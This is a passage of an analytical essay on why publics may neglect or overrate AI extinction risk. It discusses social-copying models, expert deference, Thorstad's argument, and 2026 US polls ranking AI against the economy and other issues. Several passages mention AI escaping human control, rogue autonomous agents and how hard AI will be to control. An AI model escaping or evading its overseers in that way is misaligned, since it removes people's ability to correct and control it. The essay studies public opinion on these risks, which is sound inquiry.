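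Yoon and Yang also studied a danger that grows slowly from nothing, starting when nobody is concerned about it. People see that others are calm, which keeps them calm as the danger grows. With a weight of 0.6 on others' opinions, concern can't take off until severity passes about 0.67, and with a weight of 0.7, the threshold is about 0.85. With a weight of 0.9, concern stays near 10 percent even at the maximum severity of 1. At that weight, making the danger worse doesn't raise concern, but getting people to rely more on their own learning does. For climate change, they suggest interactive simulators that let people see the effects of different policies.

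Copying can also make a society worry too much. If both issues have a severity of only 0.25 and the rest of the main case is unchanged, the chance that climate change comes first is 78 percent. One party becomes highly concerned about a problem that few people would worry about if they studied it on their own. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is slight could therefore use the same equations to explain why some communities are so afraid of it.

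### What the model leaves open

Yoon and Yang got these results by running their equations with chosen values, which they say are "not calibrated to data". They tried a wide range of severities and weights, so the neglect doesn't depend on one particular choice. The results show that copying alone could produce neglect, but not that it has done so in any real country.

The paper compares the model with American polls from 2007 to 2024. About 60 percent of Americans worried about climate change, but only about 35 percent called it a top priority for the government, against about 75 percent for the economy. From year to year, the shares calling each issue a top priority tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.77. Weber's idea that people have limited attention would predict the same pattern, even if nobody copied anyone. The pollsters also let people name both issues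 as top priorities, whereas the model forces a choice.

The model also assumes that people who learn alone judge severity correctly on average. That is plausible for prices and wages, but nobody can learn about extinction from experience, and researchers who have studied the arguments about AI still disagree. Nobody in the model hides their worry, so it contains no pluralistic ignorance. If 97 percent of both parties were concerned but showed it only half the time, concern would fall to about 8 percent under the same equations, because people would take each other's silence for calm.

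AI fits the main case less well than climate change does, because the American parties are much less divided on it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences "negligible". Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports the institute's finding that 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans want Congress to address the loss of control over AI. The gap is wider in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, but majorities of both parties, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans, say the government has done too little to regulate AI.

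Under the model, the issue has a good chance of coming first when concern is high in both parties. Yet Americans in Coleman and colleagues' survey ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight issues. If the parties mostly agree, something other than partisan division must explain that ranking.

The parties may not agree for much longer. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects already follow party lines and that politicians could easily exploit this. If beliefs about extinction also split this way, Yoon and Yang's results suggest that campaigners who spoke only to the more worried party would achieve little, because nearly everyone they could persuade would already be concerned.

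## The view that the public pays about the right attention, or too much

Downs, Caplan, Weber, and Yoon and Yang all explain how people could neglect a serious danger, but many critics think the public isn't neglecting one. Some think citizens are right to leave the subject to specialists. Others think extinction from AI is too speculative, or its prevention too unrewarding, to deserve much of anyone's time. Still others believe people already worry about it so much that they overlook more important problems.

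### Leaving the subject to specialists

Few people who drive across a bridge have checked its design. They rely on engineers, which saves everyone time. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply this division of labor to worry. Someone busy looking for a better cancer treatment may reasonably leave worrying about climate change to others, as long as enough of them do it.

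If specialists have already studied the danger from AI and governments are listening to them, one more citizen's twenty hours of reading would add almost nothing to anyone's safety. The social return to that reading would be nearly as low as the private return, so the citizen's ignorance would make sense for the country too.

People can safely defer to bridge engineers because they know who the engineers are, the engineers mostly agree, and nobody pays them to call a weak bridge safe. It is less clear whom to trust about AI. Engineers have licenses and a record of bridges that stayed up, but nobody has a record of correct predictions about extinction. AI researchers know how the systems work, but few of those in Grace's survey took a particular interest in the social effects. Specialists in existential risk have thought about the question for longer, but some may have entered the field because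 they were already worried.

Experts agree more about whether AI is dangerous than about whether it could end humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, though a loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leading AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about extinction that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

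Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analyzed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives, to look for the source of such disagreements. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, and two people who checked 200 of the results had no reservations about 196. They then used the models to compare pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and look for the premises on which each pair first differed.

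| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: how one thing leads to another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how hard AI will be to control. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, and he expects people's own AI assistants to block attacks by hostile systems, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

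This result partly supports deference. If the guests had disagreed mainly about values, citizens would have had no reason to adopt a specialist's opinion over their own. Specialists should answer questions about causes and forecasts better than other people. But these specialists haven't settled those questions, and Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months, but their views converged little. Podcast guests are also an odd sample, since a host may prefer people with bold opinions.

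Researchers' independence from the industry is also in doubt. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) found that large technology companies had funded about 10 percent of the papers at ten top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. The true share may be higher, because they counted only funding that the papers acknowledged. They also cite a study that found that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to these companies.

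Companies can influence research without anyone faking a result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical test when they looked for benefits to users' well-being, while research with Meta on possible harms to the 2020 US election used a stricter one. A 2.6 percent drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was not significant under the stricter test but would have been under the lenient one. A policy manager interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) has a similar worry about evidence from AI laboratories, because these companies want their models to look "extremely robust".

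Two examples suggest that industry research would understate the danger. Hinton left Google so he could speak freely about it, and whistleblowers at OpenAI accused the company in 2024 of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru suspect instead that people who invest in AI talk about extinction to divert attention from the harm their products already do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower the experts' estimates to correct for the industry's influence.

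The best reply to the argument from specialists is that deferring to them doesn't justify calm. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the optimists are right and the risk is zero, and a 10 percent chance that the pessimists are right and the risk is 50 percent. They should put the risk at 5 percent, which is also the median in Grace's survey. A defender could accept this and still say that citizens needn't study the subject, because officials can act on the experts' advice, as they do for bridges through building codes and inspections. But Saeri and colleagues found that experts hold AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks, and consider users and the general public most vulnerable to them. The people in charge may therefore have too little reason to act unless the public presses them.

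A panel of experts with no funding from AI companies and full access to the laboratories' internal tests would help settle this. If its members largely agreed and governments followed their advice without public pressure, most citizens could leave the subject alone. If the panel remained as divided as the podcast guests, or governments ignored it, citizens would have a stronger reason to look into the risk themselves.

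### Whether the danger is too speculative to study

Some critics think the experts are guessing, and so see no reason to defer to them. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, has called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and treats the idea as ideology, on the grounds that it lacks empirical support.

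Agar and Vilaça accept that a hostile superintelligence is possible, but they don't think that is much reason to worry. A group of friends could spend an hour listing horrible ways humanity could die out, and most would deserve little attention. A traveler offered insurance against kidnapping by terrorists should ask how often it happens at the destination. Otherwise, the same salesman could also sell the traveler insurance against alien abduction.

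They suggest asking whether people became more worried because of new evidence or for some other reason. A paper showing that a deadly fungus had begun to infect mice would be evidence that it might spread to humans, while a television series about such a fungus would not. They allow that, by this standard, ChatGPT's abilities justify worrying "a bit more" about superintelligence. But they don't estimate the risk, so their argument can't show that people worry about it too much.

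Uncertainty about a risk doesn't make it small. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much consumption a planner acting for everyone would give up to remove the danger from AI. Even with LeCun's estimate of the risk, one of the lowest from any expert, the planner would give up at least 10 percent every year, forever. The calculation assumes that advanced AI would make the economy grow by 30 percent a year and that the payment would remove the risk completely, which no known program could do.

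Jones's model assumes that spending can only partly reduce the risk. If the other assumptions of its main case hold, the best budget is zero when the risk over the coming decade is below roughly 0.24 percent. A skeptic therefore needs evidence that the risk is below a similar figure. A skeptic can't just show that nobody knows how large the risk is, and finding out more would itself take study.

### Thorstad on high risk and low reward

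In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that existential risk is high. Many people who want to reduce this risk believe that doing so has "astronomical value", because humanity could survive for millions of years. Thorstad argues that a high risk makes astronomical value less plausible, since people who escape one catastrophe would probably soon die in another.

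In the simplest version of the argument, each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the value of all the centuries gives

expected value of the future = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

Humanity can expect the equivalent of four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and almost a thousand centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

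Halving a large risk for this century only is worth no more than halving a small one. When the risk starts at 20 percent, halving it raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, the present one and four more, so the gain is half a century. When the risk starts at 2 percent, the chance of survival rises by only 1 point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century.

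If people lower the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the effort is worth less when the risk is high. The table uses the 0.1-point reduction from the earlier example of a million informed citizens.

| Risk in every century | Value of surviving this century | Gain from lowering this century's risk by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 6 months |
| 2% | 50 centuries | 5 years |
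| 0.2% | 500 centuries | 50 years |

Thorstad sees one good way for pessimists to defend the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, which is to argue that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.01 percent per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only three. He compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. That person should do a lot to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and should enjoy the time they have.

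He doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Some people expect humanity to grow wiser, or to spend more on safety as it grows richer, but he finds little evidence that either would reduce the risk enough. Others hope that settling space would protect people, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period by helping humanity manage other risks. This omission matters a lot because getting through the development of advanced AI could be the one step that makes every later century safer. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that nobody knows enough to rule out humanity surviving for a billion years. Even a modest chance of that would greatly raise the value of protecting humanity's future.

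Thorstad's argument has little effect on the social return to learning calculated earlier, $3.3 million per learner, because that figure counted only Americans alive today. They have perhaps forty years left on average, and a constant risk of 20 percent per century would shorten that by only a few percent. Thorstad accepts that benefits to living people may be enough to justify some efforts to reduce existential risk.

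The argument does greatly reduce what future generations add to the return. Suppose the population stays at eight billion and each learner lowers the risk by one in a billion. If the risk is 0.2 percent per century, each learner saves about 400,000 years of human life on average. If it is 20 percent, each saves about 4,000 years, still an excellent return on twenty hours of reading. At that higher risk, the ordinary voter from the earlier example, who lowers the risk by about three in ten trillion, would save roughly one year, and a good charity might do more with the 600 dollars that the reading costs.

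How much future generations add depends on whether the risk falls once people have learned to build advanced AI safely, which nobody can observe yet. It would be a good sign if safety methods developed for one generation of AI systems could also handle any new dangers from much more capable ones.

### Whether fear of AI crowds out other worries

Other critics say that talk of extinction skews people's priorities. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", arguing that this encourages countries to race to develop AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. The UK House of Lords also called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural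 imposition*.

Agar and Vilaça make a similar complaint about attention to climate change. People care more about saving the Siberian tiger than the sandy blind mole-rat, and they think dangers can be "charismatic" in the same way. Their main example is Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Climate change makes a duller story, and the poor suffer most of the harm. Citing Weber's idea of a finite pool of worry, Agar and Vilaça argue that people who worry too much about Skynet will worry too little about the climate.

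They offer no data on whether this happens. If fear of AI has the same effect as Covid-19 had in the studies described earlier, newspapers will write less about the climate and people will talk about it less, but they will not stop caring about it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether stories about extinction make people less concerned about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Its three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants in total, all American except for 1,500 British people in the second. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences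 in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some effects would look real by luck.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction? |
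|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | Third | +0.11 | No |

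The headlines made people take existential harm more seriously, and most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly. The exception was a drop in the second experiment that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any distraction from immediate harms is probably small. In the third experiment, all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

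But participants could rate every harm highly. They didn't have to divide a fixed amount of money or time among the harms, so the ratings can't show which one they would have dealt with first. They also answered after reading a handful of headlines, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. And the published results concern only harms from AI, so they don't test Agar and Vilaça's claim about climate change.

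Governments and charities do have to divide fixed amounts of money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulation and which experts get a hearing. Swoboda and colleagues argue that such talk has done little harm in these areas. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that has called for a pause in AI development. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased, and that organizations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding.

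These examples show that politicians can still act on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers could look for jumps in coverage of extinction, such as the one after the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, and check whether legislators and funders then spent less on present harms than their earlier records would predict. For climate change, they could repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment but ask participants to divide a fixed budget between AI and the climate. If the extinction headlines moved a large share of the money away from the climate, Agar and Vilaça would have the evidence they lack.

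Even then, the evidence would be a stronger argument against frightening stories than against careful study. If films have made people too afraid of AI, reading the arguments on both sides is one of the few things that could correct the mistake.

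## How worried people are about AI, and how they rank it against other issues

In the autumn of 2026, a large majority of Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI. That would be surprising if most people ignored the danger because they had never heard of it, or because everyone around them seemed calm. But only about a third counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, and earlier in the year hardly anyone had mentioned it when pollsters asked what the country's biggest problem was.

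### What Americans say when pollsters ask about AI

In late September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, or 73 percent in all. Another 25 percent had little or no concern, and about 2 percent had no opinion.

In a poll for Politico two weeks earlier, 17 percent of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). About half believed that AI executives who warn of this danger mean what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

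Most voters want new regulations for AI, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), says 62 percent in the same poll worried that AI might escape control and endanger humanity's future.

Sixty-four percent of adults think AI is developing too fast, according to a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

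| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% say at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development in the United States | 64% say too fast |
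| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days ending October 5 | Registered voters | Worry that AI might escape control | 62% worried |

Four pollsters using different questions all found majorities of 62 to 73 percent, so the worry is unlikely to be a quirk of one survey. Majorities in both parties share it. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

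However, people can express concern in answer to these questions even if they think disaster is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival. The 38 percent who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people find the danger alarming.

Words such as "moderate" are also hard to convert into probabilities. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5 percent. Yet 37 percent of the public call the risk from AI alone significant or almost certain. Some of them may consider 5 percent a significant risk when everyone could die. Others may have been thinking of later centuries, or of a disaster that leaves survivors. Some may have been almost certain only that AI *could* destroy humanity, not that it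 will.

Some people who fear for human survival worry more about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Experts worry about both dangers, so both answers are reasonable. But a politician who took the 73 percent as a demand for research into controlling AI would misunderstand what many of those people fear.

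### Support for rules, and what the rules would cost

Support for regulation is even more widespread than worry. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent thought it was important for the United States to set guardrails for AI. Eighty-six percent wanted companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed this.

The condition about slowing down is meant to make people consider what they would give up for safety. It is a weak test because most Americans already think AI is moving too fast and would see a delay as a second benefit. To learn how much people would give up, a pollster would have to name a sacrifice they dislike, such as higher taxes or a smaller health care budget.

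The share of people who say they want to stop AI development depends on the other answers a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent said they should slow down. The Politico poll offered a choice between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing, for its benefits. Forty-eight percent chose to pause and 31 percent to continue. Many people who would settle for a slowdown probably choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue.

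AP-NORC also found that about eight in ten adults think keeping AI under human control should be a priority for the government. The question was about priorities within AI policy, such as protecting workers or competing with other countries, so someone could rank human control first and still want Congress to put gas prices ahead of AI.

### Whether the worry is new

Polls that repeat the same question suggest that opposition to some uses of AI is growing. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 percent of voters opposed letting the government use AI to choose military targets, up from 49 percent in August 2025. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 percent of workers feared losing their job to technology, up seven points in a year. YouGov's surveys show that concern about extinction from AI has risen since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives.

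General pessimism about AI was already common before September's warnings. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its poll in March. The news about rogue AI agents between the two polls doesn't seem to have changed this judgment much, though it may have affected how people think about human survival.

In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, the median Chinese estimate of the risk to humanity was three times the American median, so Americans are not unusually pessimistic. Because the question covered every cause, it can't show whether people in China worry more about AI than Americans do.

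### Where AI comes when people choose among issues

Three weeks before the midterm elections, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important in their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85 percent named the economy, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war with Iran and 35 percent AI.

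AI did far worse when people had to name an issue themselves. In July, the Pew Research Center asked people which single issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 percent of the 2,779 registered voters surveyed gave an answer about the economy. Government ethics came next with 9 percent, followed by immigration with 7, health care with 5, and foreign policy and Trump with 4 each. AI was not among the answers that at least 4 percent of voters gave.

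The polling company Gallup asks an older question of this kind, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In April 2026, 1 percent of the 1,001 adults in the sample gave an answer that Gallup (2026) classed as "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI. The category did not rise above 1 percent in any month from October 2025 to April 2026. The share naming the environment, including climate change, was no higher.

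Pew and Gallup asked these open questions before the September warnings, so more people might have mentioned AI in the autumn. But other issues still dominated then. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that in early October inflation was more important to Americans than at any time in the four years it had led the list. In Gallup's October poll, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). The Associated Press's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reports that voters from both parties told AP-NORC they wanted the next Congress to concentrate on costs and Iran.

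On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI, health care, immigration and the war.

### Why the same public gives such different answers

Suppose a hundred voters all consider AI the fourth most important issue facing the country. If a pollster asks whether AI worries them, all hundred may say yes. All may also pick it from a list if they can choose as many issues as they like. But if the pollster asks for the most important issue, nobody will name AI, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

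When polls don't limit how many issues people can call important, people tend to choose several. The five shares that EconoTimes reports add up to 337 percent, so the average adult in the AP-NORC poll counted more than three of those five issues among the most important. Pew's October survey of 3,917 registered voters let them rate each issue separately too. In that survey, 84 percent called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The shares for other issues were 73 percent for the future of democracy, 68 for health care, 62 for education, 59 for immigration and 57 for foreign policy (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). On average, voters called about four of these six issues very important.

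The number of answers a pollster accepts makes a large difference to the results, even when people answer in their own words. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December 2025 survey of Americans' priorities for the coming year, let people name up to five issues for the government to work on. In it, 71 percent mentioned an economic issue and 44 percent mentioned immigration. When Gallup asked for the most important problem that same month, people gave about 1.4 answers on average, and only 35 percent mentioned an economic problem and 19 percent mentioned immigration.

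The next table compares a list with two open questions. The polls took place in different months, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Issue | AP-NORC, October: among the most important issues in their vote | Pew, July: the one issue they want candidates to discuss | Gallup, April: most important problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 85% | 29% | 32% |
| Health care | 69% | 5% | 3% |
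| War with Iran, or the nearest category | 64% | 4% (foreign policy) | 8% (war in the Middle East) |
| AI, or the nearest category | 35% | Under 4% | 1% (computers and technology) |

Every issue loses support in the open questions, and health care loses most of its support. Its share in Pew's open question is about one-fourteenth of its share in AP-NORC's list. If AI's 35 percent shrank by the same proportion, it would become 2.5 percent, too low for Pew to include in its published chart. The two results for AI are therefore consistent, and we would expect both if AI, like health care, is important to many people but comes first for very few.

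A list of issues also reminds people of ones they would not have thought of, and a question about AI makes them think about it, at least briefly. The CU Boulder experiments found that focusing on a risk can make it more frightening, so asking about extinction may create some of the concern that the poll records.

Open questions probably undercount concern about AI. Someone who fears that AI will take their job may answer "jobs", which Gallup would probably count under unemployment. Pew asked what people wanted candidates to talk about, and a voter who expected candidates to know nothing about AI might have named another subject. Still, the undercount would have to be very large for concern about AI to match concern about the economy.

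Questions about voting have another weakness, because people can care about an issue without having anyone to vote for. In Pew's July survey, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The next highest figure among the survey's twelve policy areas was 33 percent, for the budget deficit. In the AP-NORC poll in September, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither party could do a good job. Someone who fears AI but sees no difference between the candidates could truthfully say that AI won't affect their vote.

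The low figures from open-ended questions matter more than the high figures from questions about worry when a politician is choosing what to campaign on, because a promise on AI will win few votes from people who are thinking about grocery bills. A politician deciding whether a safety law would be unpopular should look instead at the 86 percent who favor independent standards.

### How closely people follow the news, and what they find hard

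People can say that AI frightens them without knowing anything about it. Quinnipiac's results are weak evidence that some people's views are vague. Only about 2 percent had no opinion on whether AI might threaten human survival, but 12 percent couldn't say whether human misuse or autonomous agents worried them more. Someone who fears AI without knowing what it might do would answer this way, but so would someone who had studied both dangers and thought them equally serious.

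AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults on how closely they paid attention to information about twelve topics in July and August. AI wasn't one of them, but the answers show how much effort people put into following public affairs in general.

| Topic | Follow it extremely or very closely |
|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 60% |
| Health care | 46% |
| US involvement overseas | 40% |
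| The environment | 38% |
| Jobs and unemployment | 33% |
| Foreign affairs | 30% |
| The federal budget | 25% |
| Abortion | 24% |

Downs would expect people to follow subjects that help them with their own decisions. The top and bottom of the table fit this fairly well, because shoppers can use information about prices, while almost nobody can use information about the federal budget. But more people closely follow American involvement overseas than follow jobs and unemployment, which affect most households more directly. A war was in the news at the time, and Weber would say people were paying attention to what alarmed them.

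Attention can also fade quickly. The share of people who closely followed information about abortion, which has divided American politics for decades, fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2026. The interest in AI that followed the September warnings may not last either.

These figures are self-reported, and some people probably overstate how closely they follow the news. Even so, 39 percent say they follow inflation only somewhat closely or less. It would be surprising if more people kept up with technical arguments about whether anyone can control advanced AI than with inflation. A better test would ask people to explain how AI could cause extinction without being malicious, or to say how likely AI researchers think extinction is.

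Checking information seems to be harder for people than finding it. Forty-nine percent of adults said it was easy to find factual information on subjects that interested them, but only 37 percent said it was easy to know whether information was true. A reader could spend the twenty hours of study assumed earlier learning the main arguments about AI and still not know which experts to believe, in which case an informed opinion costs more than 600 dollars.

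Verification by scientists also persuades fewer people than it used to. In 2020, 63 percent of adults were extremely or very likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it. By 2026, that had fallen to 49 percent, though it was still far higher than for verification by the federal government, the media or business. People may therefore be less ready to accept warnings from AI researchers, and the researchers' disagreements about AI give them another reason to hesitate.

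### How the five explanations fare

The polls count most against the simplest explanation based on ignorance, which is that people are calm because they don't know anyone considers AI dangerous. They can't entirely refute Alfour's belief that most citizens have never heard of the danger, because someone who first hears of it from a pollster may still say they are somewhat concerned. But about half of Americans said that AI executives sincerely believe their own warnings, which suggests that much of the public has heard them.

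People can worry about AI even if Downs's theory is right. Hearing a famous scientist's warning on the way to work takes no effort, and it may be enough to make someone worry without making them read further. The theory is less able to explain why people who are already convinced of the risk rank AI low. In the earlier example, the victory of a party that would cut the risk of extinction by an extra 0.1 percentage points was worth 10,000 dollars to each American, probably more than a voter could expect to gain from its policy on prices. Voters who already believe this of one party don't need to study anything else before putting AI near the top of their list. If they put it near the bottom, the effort of learning can't be the main reason.

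The parties could be the reason voters rank AI low. Since half of Americans agree with neither party on AI, few voters can believe that the result of an election will change the risk by much. This fits Downs's theory, in which a voter's interest in an election depends on the difference between the parties. This explanation predicts that AI would rise in voters' rankings if the parties took clearly different positions on it, even if nobody became more worried.

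The evidence for Caplan's theory is mixed. If people chose their beliefs for comfort, we would not expect 63 percent to see at least a moderate risk that a new technology could destroy humanity. People in more than one party hold this belief, so party loyalty can't explain most of it. But the theory also says that people can hold extreme opinions when those opinions have no practical consequences, and the 17 percent of Americans who chose "almost certain" look like an example. In July, fewer than 4 percent of voters named AI as the issue they most wanted to hear about from candidates. Many of the 17 percent may be expressing a mood, or may think that candidates can do nothing about the risk.

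When asked directly, most Americans don't dismiss the risk of an AI disaster. Psychologists who emphasize availability, the ease with which examples come to mind, would have expected people to dismiss a disaster that has never happened. Weber's finite pool of worry fits these answers better, if the limit applies to attention rather than concern, as the Covid-19 studies found. In 2026, people were thinking about prices and the war with Iran, but they could still worry about AI when someone brought it up.

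News of a sufficiently dramatic event can bring an issue to mind within weeks. In Gallup's monthly polls, the share of people who named war in the Middle East as the country's most important problem rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to 5 percent in March and 8 percent in April. The share who named technology stayed at 1 percent or below throughout, which is too low for these figures to show whether the war distracted people from AI.

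If people copy each other's calm about AI, it is unclear why so many are worried. They may worry in private without knowing how many others do. Or they may follow their friends and the news in deciding how much priority to give AI, but not in judging how dangerous it is. People play down such influences. In the AP-NORC survey of 1,036 adults, only 11 percent said they were extremely or very likely to consider information factual because most people thought it was true, and 12 percent because their friends and family did. But another 37 and 42 percent, respectively, said they were moderately likely to, and people often don't notice how much others influence them.

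Like Coleman and colleagues' ranking, the polls are difficult to explain with Yoon and Yang's model. Majorities of both parties are worried about AI, yet it still ranks far behind the economy. The model might still hold if people worry much less intensely about AI than about prices, because a yes-or-no measure of worry counts slight unease and constant fear the same.

Those who think the public pays about the right amount of attention to AI can argue that people who worry about it but rank it below prices may have weighed the two carefully. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says AI is important but is not, and should not be, most Americans' main concern, according to 商傳媒. It is harder to argue, as some critics do, that fear of extinction has crowded out other worries, at least among voters. Almost twice as many adults counted the war with Iran among their most important issues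 as counted AI, and about twice as many counted health care.

Support for independent safety standards also fits the idea that citizens sensibly leave the subject to specialists, because it means asking someone qualified to check AI systems. But people can only rely on specialists if they believe the specialists are doing the work. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 percent of voters thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54 percent thought the same of Congress. So trust in the government to deal with AI is not why most voters rank it low.

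## Whether people pay attention when AI affects them directly

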